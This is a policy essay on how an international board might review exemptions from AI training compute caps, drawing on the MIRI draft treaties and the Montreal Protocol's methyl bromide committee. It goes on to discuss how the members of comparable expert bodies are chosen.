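# Technical boards for AI training exemptions: composition, expertise and independence

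## What an exemption board is asked to decide

An exemption board judges requests from developers, institutes or states (the applicants) to carry out AI training runs that a moratorium or cap would otherwise forbid. Proposals to halt or limit the development of advanced AI usually allow exceptions for medicine, safety research or other work that seems to carry little danger. No such board appears to exist as of late November 2026. The closest descriptions of its role are in a handful of draft treaties, which no government has adopted and which leave much of that role undefined.

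### Training runs, FLOP and caps

Current AI models consist mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A training run adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes a large body of data. Developers split this data into tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. A frontier training run is at or near the largest scale or highest capability reached so far.

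The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total over the whole run shows how much computation went into the model. A compute cap is a legal limit on that total. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller computations, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count.

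A hypothetical applicant wants to train a medical model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand Nvidia H100s, which are widely used for AI training, would take about five weeks at their full rated speed, or ten weeks at half that speed. Whether the applicant needs an exemption depends on where the cap is set.

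### The two MIRI drafts

The most detailed rules on exemptions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its proposal has two versions, which differ on the points that matter to a board. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revision, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

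Both drafts set the same limits. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The invented medical model exceeds the first cap three times over. Post-training is further training of a model after its main run, and both drafts also count any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal, but the state concerned would have to report them before they start. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

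This cap is well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the medical model's. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A board working under the MIRI cap would therefore spend much of its time on runs that nobody in the industry would call frontier.

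Scher and colleagues defend the low figure as a buffer. They cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the medical model's excess over the cap equals about one year of progress, and a run within the cap this year may produce capabilities that would have required a run over the cap last year. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they limit computation as a proxy. The need for a proxy is also the best argument for exemptions, since a FLOP count doesn't show whether a model is for reading scans or for general reasoning.

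The procedures diverge more than the numbers do.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | At first only the United States and China |
| Technical organ | Technical Secretariat of a new International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 30 days without a reply count as approval, unless the agency extends the period | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
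| Exemptions above 10^24 FLOP | Two-thirds vote of the Council | The technical body grants them, and either Council member may veto |
| Reviewers' qualifications | None given | None given |

Under *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency's silence after 30 days counts as approval, but only for training runs in the reporting band. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside that band, so silence does not approve it. Even within the band, the agency may extend the 30 days as often as it likes, and the state can only appeal against excessive delay. The 2025 revision drops the silence rule.

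The revision gives the United States and China much more power over exemptions, which both texts call carve-outs. Article III of the If Anyone Builds It draft gives every Council member one vote. If two-thirds means ten of the fifteen members, the ten elected members could grant an exemption against the wishes of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. (Article III also prescribes a simple majority for every decision it does not list, so it would need to be reconciled with Article IV.) In the revision, the Council takes its own initiatives only by consensus, but the Coalition Technical Body grants exemptions, which stand unless Washington or Beijing objects. Either government then gets a second chance to stop the run, because any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval by inspectors, even if it is exempted. Exempted runs may also use only training techniques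 from an approved list.

Both texts list medical technology, safety evaluations and self-driving vehicles among the activities that might qualify, along with other activities that the Director-General, the head of the technical organ, deems safe. It isn't clear whether the Director-General must also find the named activities safe or whether medical technology is presumed to be. Nor is it clear who decides whether a given training run belongs to an exempt activity. An exemption board would decide, for example, whether a model of 100 billion parameters counts as medical technology given whatever else it has learned, since a vote to exempt "medical technology" does not settle that.

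The drafts say almost nothing about the people who would do this work. They list a division for "Technical Reviews" and say how the Council appoints the Director-General. The inspectors in the revision represent two governments, which establishes whom they answer to but not what expertise they have. MIRI adds that representatives of each signatory would staff the division that controls research. Neither draft sets the number of reviewers, lists the disciplines they should cover, or includes a rule on conflicts of interest, so anyone who adopts either text still has to design the board. The web draft does warn that its writers are not policymakers, and it calls its thresholds guesses and leaves most details to annexes that nobody has written in full.

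### Other proposals, and the position in late 2026

Other treaty plans describe the reviewing body in even less detail or give it a different task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the field and finds proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest comes from Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), under which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Several authors add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. Tolga Bilge, for instance, sets it at 10^23 FLOP and would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under his plan, the medical applicant could not get its own permit and would have to persuade the joint laboratory to build the model. Scholefield and colleagues favour an international network of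 government AI safety institutes that would audit models, information security and governance practices above a threshold and could pause development. This network would supervise work that is already lawful, whereas an exemption board decides whether to allow work that is otherwise prohibited.

The body most similar to an exemption board is the expert council that Finke (2026) discusses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The council would judge when states can safely raise the cap for everybody, while a board would judge whether one applicant may exceed it, but in both cases the question is hard to frame. States could ask the council for the overall probability of catastrophe with and without the limit. Finke expects trouble with this, because governments may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or may be more or less cautious, and would then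 feel that the council had taken a sovereign decision from them. States could instead ask whether developers have solved specified technical problems. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions and that the states then decide whether to agree to them. The equivalent for exemptions would be for the board to make narrow technical findings and a political body to make the final decision.

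Governments discussed frontier AI at length in the autumn of 2026, but none of the initiatives described here proposed an exemption board. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The proposals from that month's UN General Assembly in Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* include conventions, testing and incident reporting, but no board for training runs. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, favoured a small incident-reporting pilot over "an elaborate new international architecture", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. In November six countries and ten companies backed a "Paris call" under which the companies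 accept some independent testing. The United States and China had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that enforcement remains unclear.

Industry and academic plans also do not provide for exemptions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their own standards authority, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American securities firms regulate themselves (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 18 November 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on development. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a paper of 16 November in which Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University calls for confidential notification and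 risk assessment, but expressly not for a licensing regime. The scientific panels of the UN and the EU advise but do not license. These plans probably leave out exemptions because none of them includes a general prohibition that would make exemptions necessary.

### Is the run safe, is it needed, and can anyone check its conditions?

A request for an exemption raises three questions, and they call for different kinds of judgement.

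The board has to forecast whether the model will be safe, because the model does not yet exist when the board considers it. A medical purpose offers limited reassurance. Published medical text probably falls well short of 5 trillion tokens, so the applicant would have to make up the rest with general text, patient records or biological sequences. General text produces general abilities, and sequence data might produce a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Reviewers can test smaller models beforehand and unfinished versions during the run, and both MIRI drafts let the technical organ pause a run it is monitoring if worrying capabilities appear. However, Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. In an experiment Finke recounts, paid testers spent over 3,000 hours in total without finding a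 single method that drew harmful output from a model in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

If the evidence is this weak, a lot depends on who has to produce it. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, so he looks for tests that would convince them, such as a trial of whether non-experts can build a bioweapon with its help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. The second position seems right for exemptions, because the applicant is asking to depart from a prohibition already in force. The board should refuse if the dossier (the documents, code, data access and test results that the applicant supplies) leaves the question of safety open.

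To judge need, the board would compare the proposed model with what the applicant could do under the cap. The applicant could train a model of about 33 billion parameters on the same 5 trillion tokens and stay at 10^24 FLOP. Or it could post-train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 167 billion tokens of medical data before reaching 10^23 FLOP. The board would want to know how much worse these substitutes are at diagnosis or treatment, for which patients, and whether the proposed model's advantage is worth having. Doctors and health economists can answer much of that, while AI engineers can answer only the part about model performance.

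Neither MIRI draft contains a test of need, so an activity may qualify if it is safe enough. But the board can never be sure that a run is harmless, so each approval carries some risk of error, and it makes little sense to accept that risk for a model that adds nothing to those already available. Without a test of need, the cap would also become an ordinary licensing threshold that every developer with a good safety team could expect to cross. Exemption schemes in other fields include such a test, among them the one for the pesticide methyl bromide under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The drawbacks are that need is hard to measure, that a test invites lobbying, and that developers would have to justify even harmless runs.

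Inspectors and security engineers have to judge whether the conditions can be checked, assuming that the applicant might cheat. Suppose the board would allow the medical model on condition that the run stays below 3 × 10^24 FLOP, uses only the declared data, and yields a model that serves only hospitals. Inspectors with access to the chips can check the first condition and, with more effort, the second. The third is much harder to check, because once a copy of the parameters leaves the applicant's control, nobody can recall it, and whoever holds it can train it further for other purposes. Finke observes that conditions for raising a cap generally trade accuracy against verifiability. That applies here too, since the FLOP limit is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, and the much more important restriction to hospitals is nearly impossible to police from outside. Finke also expects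 companies to try to satisfy the letter of any condition, regardless of its purpose.

The answers depend on one another, because a finding that the medical model is safe in hospitals is only as useful as the means of keeping it there. Recording them separately still helps, because it shows an applicant what to change. An applicant that fails on need can come back with a smaller model or a better clinical case. One that fails on checking can offer to keep the parameters in a monitored facility and let hospitals send in their queries. The training run would be the same, but the board may decide differently.

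## How the methyl bromide committee reviewed exemptions from a global ban

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and plant diseases. Farmers treat soil with it before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and fumigation firms use it on flour mills and stored food. It also destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so the states in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to phase it out. Developed countries had to end production and imports by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 1 January 2015. The treaty lets states exempt uses they consider critical. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of outside experts, has reviewed the exemption requests since 2003 and is the closest existing counterpart to an AI exemption board.

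### From a grower's application to a decision by states

Only states can ask for an exemption. The committee's parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), explains the procedure in its *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005). A grower or company applies to its own government. If the government finds that the user has no feasible alternative and that going without methyl bromide would disrupt the market, it sends the treaty's secretariat a request, called a nomination, which must arrive by 24 January. Subgroups of the committee have three weeks in February to study the nomination and draft questions, the state has until late March to answer them, and the full committee meets in April.

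TEAP reviews the committee's findings in May, and a working group of states discusses them in the summer. A state that disagrees can send more evidence by early August, and the committee then reconsiders the request. The annual Meeting of the Parties, which is open to every state in the treaty, decides towards the end of the year and may attach conditions. The government then allots the exempted amount to users and reports how they used it.

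TEAP's review is not fully independent, because the panel includes the co-chairs of its committees. The two people who lead the methyl bromide committee help to check their own work. TEAP may change a draft, but it must forward the committee's final report unaltered, with any comments of its own. Neither body can grant exemptions, and the terms of reference bar both from recommending policy. Finke similarly advised that experts should propose any increase in a compute cap and states should decide whether to adopt it.

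The procedure is slow. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the applications, and according to its *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a full round can take up to three years. In an emergency, a country may use up to 20 tonnes without prior approval, and the experts review the case afterwards. According to TEAP, no country had used this emergency option by mid-2005.

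### The criteria and the three verdicts

States adopted the criteria for critical uses in 1997, and *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), a background paper by the UN Environment Programme's ozone secretariat, reproduces them. A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, states should permit new production only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and the state shows a proper effort to develop alternatives and get them approved.

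The committee judges all of this except market disruption, which the nominating government determines for itself. On the 2005 form, an official does so by ticking "yes" and signing.

The states found it harder to agree on when an alternative was too expensive. In 2003 they considered setting a threshold of $24 per kilogram, adjusted for the damage that the substance does to ozone, but agreed on neither the figure nor the approach. Instead they decided that a state citing cost in a nomination after 2004 had to describe its own method, using indicators such as lost revenue per hectare, and that TEAP would assess the claim by that method. The state seeking an exemption thus chose how to measure its own need, although the experts could still reject the result.

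Up to 2004, TEAP either recommended a nomination or said it was "unable to recommend" or "unable to assess" it. States later changed "unable to recommend" to "not recommended". The experts can also recommend part of the nominated amount. "Unable to assess" means that the nomination lacks the information needed to judge it, and the committee has to explain what is missing.

An AI board would need the verdict "unable to assess" too. Suppose the hypothetical medical applicant sends a dossier without any tests of smaller models. If the board could only approve or refuse, a refusal might look like a finding that the model is dangerous. "Unable to assess" would leave the prohibition in place without implying that, and the applicant would know which tests to run.

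### Members, money and secrets in 2004

The committee had 39 members in 2004, more than the 20 to 35 its terms of reference suggested. Twelve came from developing countries, well short of the goal of about half. Eleven had served for ten years or more and another ten for at least five. By a count of the affiliations in UNEP's list, 21 of the 39 worked for governments, mostly in research institutes. Eight members lived in the United States. Five of those worked for federal agencies, including two at EPA, which collects American applications. Two members worked for fumigation companies, and a third for a Japanese fumigation association.

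With rare exceptions, members received no pay for their time. The treaty's trust fund covered travel for those from developing countries, at about $55,000 per meeting for 11 people. Members from developed countries had to find their own funding, usually from the government, organisation or company that employed them. The terms of reference required all members to serve in a personal capacity and accept no instructions. But an employer that pays a member's salary and air fare can influence the member without giving instructions, because it can stop paying.

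The volunteers had a heavy workload. EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* lists 15 chapters in the American request for that year, from ham to forest seedlings, totaling 684 pages. The timetable adopted in 2004 would give the subgroups three weeks for a first reading of these chapters and every other country's nominations.

The committee used two disclosure forms to manage conflicts of interest. The annual form covered business and financial interests in ozone-depleting substances or their alternatives, and any company money that paid for the member's participation. The committee's co-chairs kept these forms, except their own, which TEAP's co-chairs kept. On the second form, members declared any interest in a particular application and assigned it to one of 13 types. These ranged from holding a responsible job with the applicant, through research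 funded by an interested party, to living in the country that sent the nomination, which members did not have to declare. The list also distinguished officials who had worked on a nomination from colleagues at the same agency who had not, which was important because two committee members were EPA employees.

The co-chairs then checked the type and chose one of three responses:

- The member leaves the room and takes no part.
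- The member stays but only answers technical questions.
- The member takes full part in the discussion and decision.

Anyone who had helped prepare a nomination, or who had a financial or professional interest in the outcome, had to recuse themselves, meaning withdraw from all discussion of that nomination. The scale lets a committee use a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving that person a say. Its weakness is that the co-chairs checked only the interests that members chose to report.

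Confidential business data posed a different problem, because the committee's reports go to every state. In 2004, TEAP proposed that if it could not write a report without revealing such data, it would inform the state concerned. The state could then waive confidentiality for some or all of the data, or accept a report written without them. Since the state has to prove its case, leaving out the data would probably hurt its chances. The current rules, in UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, restrict access to drafts and materials but do not include this choice.

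### Why states reopened the rules in 2004

At an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004, states ordered a review of the committee. According to UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/5*, they wanted clearer explanations of its verdicts, a more efficient process, more members from developing countries, more people with practical experience of replacing methyl bromide, and expertise in agricultural economics. An informal consultation in Buenos Aires had already called for full transparency, on the grounds that the decisions had major effects on the countries making nominations.

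Some of the draft text in UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) went much further. It was in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on it. One passage would have let the committee recommend cuts for wasteful use only where a state was clearly making no effort to cover treated fields or was still using gas mixtures long proven to be stronger than necessary. Another would have left each state to estimate how much of its stock was available. In support, the draft cited the exemption scheme for other ozone-depleting chemicals, where stocks had sometimes reached six times a country's request and states had never cut a request because of them.

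Neither passage appears in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, which states adopted at the end of 2004. Under that text, the nominating state still bears the burden of proof, and exemptions must comply fully with the 1997 criteria. If the committee recommends a cut or a refusal, it must explain its reasoning, cite evidence, and show where alternatives work in similar circumstances. The state can reply with further evidence, which the committee must consider in a reassessment. The committee must also explain any difference in how it treats requests for the same use.

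States changed the membership rules as well. They named eight fields that the committee should cover, including weed control, agricultural economics and the regulatory approval of alternatives. They told the co-chairs to aim for a balance between members from developed and developing countries within two years, and let the committee consult outside experts on particular cases. They agreed only that members should sign a declaration on conflicts of interest, and left its wording for later.

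Most of these changes would suit an AI board, since an applicant can answer a reasoned refusal and outsiders can criticise it. The requirement that states approve the committee's standard assumptions is more doubtful. The committee must now submit these assumptions for approval every year, including, for instance, how much gas a user needs if a plastic film holds it in the soil. States must also approve its table of the conditions in which alternatives are feasible before the committee may use it. This makes the verdicts more predictable, but it lets governments influence many cases at once without pressing any individual member. If applicants' governments could approve an AI board's assumptions about, say, how well tests on small models predict the behaviour of large ones, the board's independence in individual cases would matter much less.

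### Conflict-of-interest rules and current declarations

States returned to conflicts of interest two years later. UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19* counted an interest as a conflict only if it would influence the expert's work, and such influence is very hard to prove. The decision also required TEAP to publish a short annual account of any conflicts and how it had resolved them.

The present rules, set out in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, date from 2012 and call it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict of interest. A member has a conflict if a reasonable person would think that a current interest of the member, or of the member's partner or dependant, does or appears to significantly impair the member's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Members must declare their interests every year and report any important change within 30 days. They may withhold details for reasons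 such as national security or commercial secrecy, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. Conflicts include a pending job application, but not the mere possibility of applying for a job, strong opinions, or past interests that can no longer reasonably affect a member's judgement.

Enforcement starts with consultation and, if that fails, moves to compulsory recusal. The co-chairs can recuse an ordinary member, who may appeal to TEAP, where recusal requires a three-fourths majority. Recusing a co-chair or another TEAP member always requires a three-fourths vote of the panel. A little over a quarter of the panel can therefore keep a conflicted colleague on a case. The 2012 guidelines do not repeat the duty to publish an annual account of conflicts, so outsiders can read each member's declaration but may never learn who was recused from which nomination.

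UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* contains the declarations of 16 people, most of them signed in January 2026. Seven of the 16 were already on the committee in 2004. Terms last at most four years, but states set no limit on reappointment, and presumably few people know this subject well.

One member, from the Philippines, declares on his form that he is president of a company that fumigates tobacco and grain, but further down he states that he has no employment, directorships or other positions. He may have understood that heading to mean jobs elsewhere. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* listed the company as his affiliation in its 2025 edition, but a year later described him as an independent expert. He has not hidden the company, but anyone who read only the later listing or the entry on employment would miss the connection. The secretariat published the form as it stood.

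In a much clearer declaration, a consulting expert reports that he works for Draslovka, a manufacturer of fumigants that compete with methyl bromide, that he has a proprietary interest in a substance or process under review, and that the company pays for his participation. He has an interest in refusals, because each refused exemption could bring his employer customers. Industry ties also exist in more senior posts elsewhere in the system. UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* shows that a co-chair of that sister committee is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes several of the chemical families at issue under the treaty. The rules allow such people to serve, and rely on disclosure, recusal and a balance of affiliations to contain the risk.

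### How much the United States asked for and received

The US record covers the first years of the ban. EPA gives the amounts as percentages of US consumption in 1991, which was about 25,500 tonnes. The tonnages and the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Year of use | Requested | Granted | Share of request granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39% (about 9,900 tonnes) | 37% (about 9,400 tonnes) | 95% |
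| 2006 | 35% (about 8,900 tonnes) | 32% (about 8,200 tonnes) | 91% |
| 2007 | 29% (about 7,400 tonnes) | 26% (about 6,600 tonnes) | 90% |
| 2008 | 23% (about 5,900 tonnes) | 21% (about 5,400 tonnes) | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5% (about 5,000 tonnes) | 16.7% (about 4,300 tonnes) | 86% |

In 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban, the United States had to keep production and net imports to 30 percent of the 1991 level. Its exemption for 2005, the first year of the ban, was larger, at 37 percent of that level. The figures are not fully comparable, because countries also set a limit on new production for critical uses and required users to take anything above it from stocks.

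Some states and environmental groups had opposed generous exemptions, while chemical companies argued that they could not foresee substitutes for every use. The high approval rate could mean that governments and industry influenced the reviews to get users what they wanted, and the government employees on the committee and the company money also fit that suspicion. But the rate could also reflect competent screening, because governments screened applications before sending them on and could see from earlier rounds what the experts would accept. The United States received less than it asked for every year, and by 2009 the amount granted was less than half that of 2005.

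EPA's table also omits the most useful figure, the amount that the experts recommended. TEAP published its evaluations separately, for example in *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004). If states regularly granted more than the experts recommended, the pressure influenced the political decision. If the recommendations themselves were generous, the committee would bear more of the responsibility. Requests and grants alone cannot show which happened, so they do not establish that anyone captured the committee. An AI board should publish the amounts requested, recommended and granted in one place.

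The exemptions also lasted much longer than the word "temporary" in the 2004 rules might suggest. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) is a final rule on exempted use in 2016, eleven years after the American phase-out date. The committee was still reviewing new requests in TEAP's *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024), by which time the ban also covered developing countries.

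### What carries over to AI training

The test of need carries over best to AI training. For the invented medical model, the smaller model under the cap corresponds to the feasible alternative, and an existing model that the applicant could adapt corresponds to existing stocks of methyl bromide. Minimised use would mean the smallest run that achieves the medical purpose, and the applicant might have to show that it is working on methods that need less computation. However, the board should set the measure of benefit itself and judge the whole case for need, including the part that the ozone treaty lets a government certify.

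The precedent offers almost no help with judging safety. Scientists know roughly how much ozone a tonne of methyl bromide destroys, so the committee never has to forecast whether an exempted use will be harmless or catastrophic. The harm also grows with the amount used, so partial approval makes sense. A state that receives 90 percent of its request does about 90 percent of the damage. A board reviewing training runs cannot assume this, because cutting the medical run from 3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP might leave a dangerous ability intact while making the model useless to doctors.

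Mistakes are also easier to correct with methyl bromide than with AI training. States have normally granted exemptions for one year at a time, so they can refuse the next request if a decision was too generous. A trained model still exists after its exemption expires, and copies may spread. For the same reason, the emergency rule that lets states use 20 tonnes before a review has no safe equivalent for a training run above the cap.

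Secrecy would be a much larger obstacle for an AI board than for the methyl bromide committee. TEAP expects confidential information to be a key element of a methyl bromide nomination only "in rare instances", and much of the evidence on alternatives comes from published field trials. An AI developer would probably regard most of its training plan as secret. If it could choose between disclosing the plan to every state and having the board write its report without it, it would often choose the second, and the board would have little to assess.

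The methyl bromide timetable would also be too slow for AI training exemptions. Under the schedule in UNEP's 2004 paper, states could submit nominations almost two years before an exemption took effect. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the medical applicant could reach the same capability after two years with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a third of the MIRI cap, so the applicant would no longer need an exemption.

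## Dividing the seats among experts, state delegates and independent members

Members of the methyl bromide committee serve in a personal capacity, but more than half of those on it in 2004 worked for governments. The founders of an AI exemption board can avoid that ambiguity by deciding in advance how many seats go to technical experts, state delegates and independent members. State delegates would be allowed to take instructions from a government, but independent members could not take them from a government or a developer.

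### What each kind of member contributes

Experts can assess the technical evidence in an applicant's dossier. The hypothetical medical applicant might submit tests of a 5-billion-parameter model as evidence of how its 100-billion-parameter model would behave, and a board without experts would have to rely on the applicant's interpretation of those tests. The main objection to giving experts seats is that technical knowledge doesn't give them the right to decide how much risk the public should bear for better diagnoses. The board can address this by having experts report findings and leaving the decision to governments. But a finding that a model is "safe enough" is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, so governments would have to state in advance what risk they accept.

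State delegates can commit their governments to carrying out the board's decisions. If the board approves the medical run on condition that inspectors watch the chips, the state that hosts the chips has to let them in. A state that had no part in the decision may also feel free to ignore it and allow runs of its own. However, a delegate under instructions votes as the government at home wants, whatever the dossier contains. Defenders of delegates can reply that governments will try to influence the board anyway, and that it is better for them to do so openly through a delegate than through a supposedly neutral scientist on the state payroll. This argument supports giving delegates seats, but it is a weak reason to let them vote on whether a model is safe.

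The argument for independent members is that states distrust each other's officials. The US government is unlikely to accept a Chinese official's assurance that a Chinese training run is harmless, and the Chinese government would presumably be as wary of an American official's. Someone who takes orders from neither government and from no developer has a better chance of convincing both. Critics can object that independent members are accountable to nobody and have no power to enforce their findings, so a government can disregard a finding it dislikes. But if the members publish their reasons, a government has to overrule them in public. Publicity probably has less effect on the strongest states, as the American reaction to the UN's AI panel suggests.

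These categories overlap because expertise concerns what members know, while being a state delegate or an independent member concerns whom they answer to. An expert can sit as either, depending largely on the appointment rules.

### How four existing bodies choose their members

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes annual reports on the technology. The EU's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, a review committee recommends which substances states should ban or restrict. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee oversees all research with live smallpox virus.

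| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | Term | Regional balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel (40 members) | Candidates answer an open call, and states may nominate | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | At most two members per nationality or employer |
| EU panel (60) | Experts apply | European Commission | Two years, renewable | At most three per country, and at least 80% from the EU and its close partners |
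| Stockholm committee (31) | Governments | Conference of the Parties | Four years, at most two terms in a row | 8 African, 8 Asian and Pacific, 7 Western and other, 5 Latin American and Caribbean, 3 Central and Eastern European |
| WHO smallpox committee (a chair, 16 members and two laboratory representatives) | States may nominate* | Director-General* | Up to four years, renewable* | Members from all WHO regions |

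The starred entries come from WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, which do not mention the smallpox committee and may not apply to it in full. For example, the regulations forbid votes on scientific questions, but Walgate reports in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the smallpox committee voted to recommend a genetic engineering proposal.

The UN panel had the most competitive selection. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the Secretary-General proposed 40, according to *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote, limit the panel to non-military AI and to reports that do not prescribe policy.

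The United States nevertheless demanded a recorded vote on the panel's proposed members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, and two Americans got seats despite their government's opposition, as Desmarais notes in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also quotes her as calling the selection "nontransparent" and refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies. Washington objected this strongly to a panel that only writes reports, so it would be very unlikely to obey a similar panel that could approve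 or refuse training runs.

States had to vote on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about the Russian nominee, so it abstained on the whole list. A single vote on a list stops governments from striking out individual scientists they dislike, but one disputed name can reduce support for the whole body. An AI board could keep the single vote and let states raise objections to named candidates before the list is final.

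The UN's limit of two members per nationality also balances the panel less than it seems to. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two Americans and two Chinese, but at least eleven of the 40 members have ties to an American university or company. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon, the Senegalese and Latvian members teach at Princeton, and the French member works for Google DeepMind. These ties do not show that the members favour American interests, but the United States can put pressure on people who live or work there, and Beijing would surely notice the numbers. An AI board should count members towards the quotas of both the country where they work and their country of nationality.

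One authority can appoint a body for its own use, as the European Commission did with the EU panel. Experts could apply between June and September 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), and on 1 June 2026 the Commission announced the 60 it had chosen (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Ten are nationals of countries outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, including two Americans and one Chinese national, according to the Commission's published list. That may suit a European regulator, but neither the US nor the Chinese government would accept the result as binding.

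Members of the EU panel may not seek or take instructions. A simple majority can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and a third of the members can back a request for a developer's documents, but the AI Office may refuse the request. An exemption board should not depend on another office for its evidence. If the applicant withholds a document that the board needs, the board can decline to clear the run. The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, which shows that a standing body can react to events. By contrast, the Stockholm committee normally meets once a year.

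The smallpox committee's work is the most similar to an exemption board's, because it oversees dangerous research that only two states can carry out. Russia keeps its stocks of the remaining virus at a laboratory called VECTOR, and the United States keeps its stocks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The WHO's membership page lists one representative of each laboratory separately from the ordinary members, so outsiders can see who speaks for the institutions under review. The ordinary seats are less evenly split between the two countries. Three of the 16 members have American affiliations, including a retired CDC division director, and none has a Russian one.

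### How the Stockholm committee split over endosulfan

The Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members* describes the members of the Stockholm committee as "government-designated experts". The committee first screens a chemical for persistence, build-up in living things, long-range spread and toxicity. It then judges whether the likely harm warrants global action, and finally looks at the social and economic effects of possible controls. The Conference of the Parties, which includes all the treaty's states, makes the decision.

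Endosulfan, an insecticide, divided the committee at all three stages. In 2008 a majority voted that it met the screening criteria. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fourth meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-4)* (2008) records that the members from China and India refused to take part because they objected to voting. A year later India's member called that vote "null and void" and walked out of the group drafting the next report, complaining that it had left out his information. China's member supported him on procedure. According to IISD's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC* (2009), the committee then voted 22 to 1, with three abstentions, to move to the last stage.

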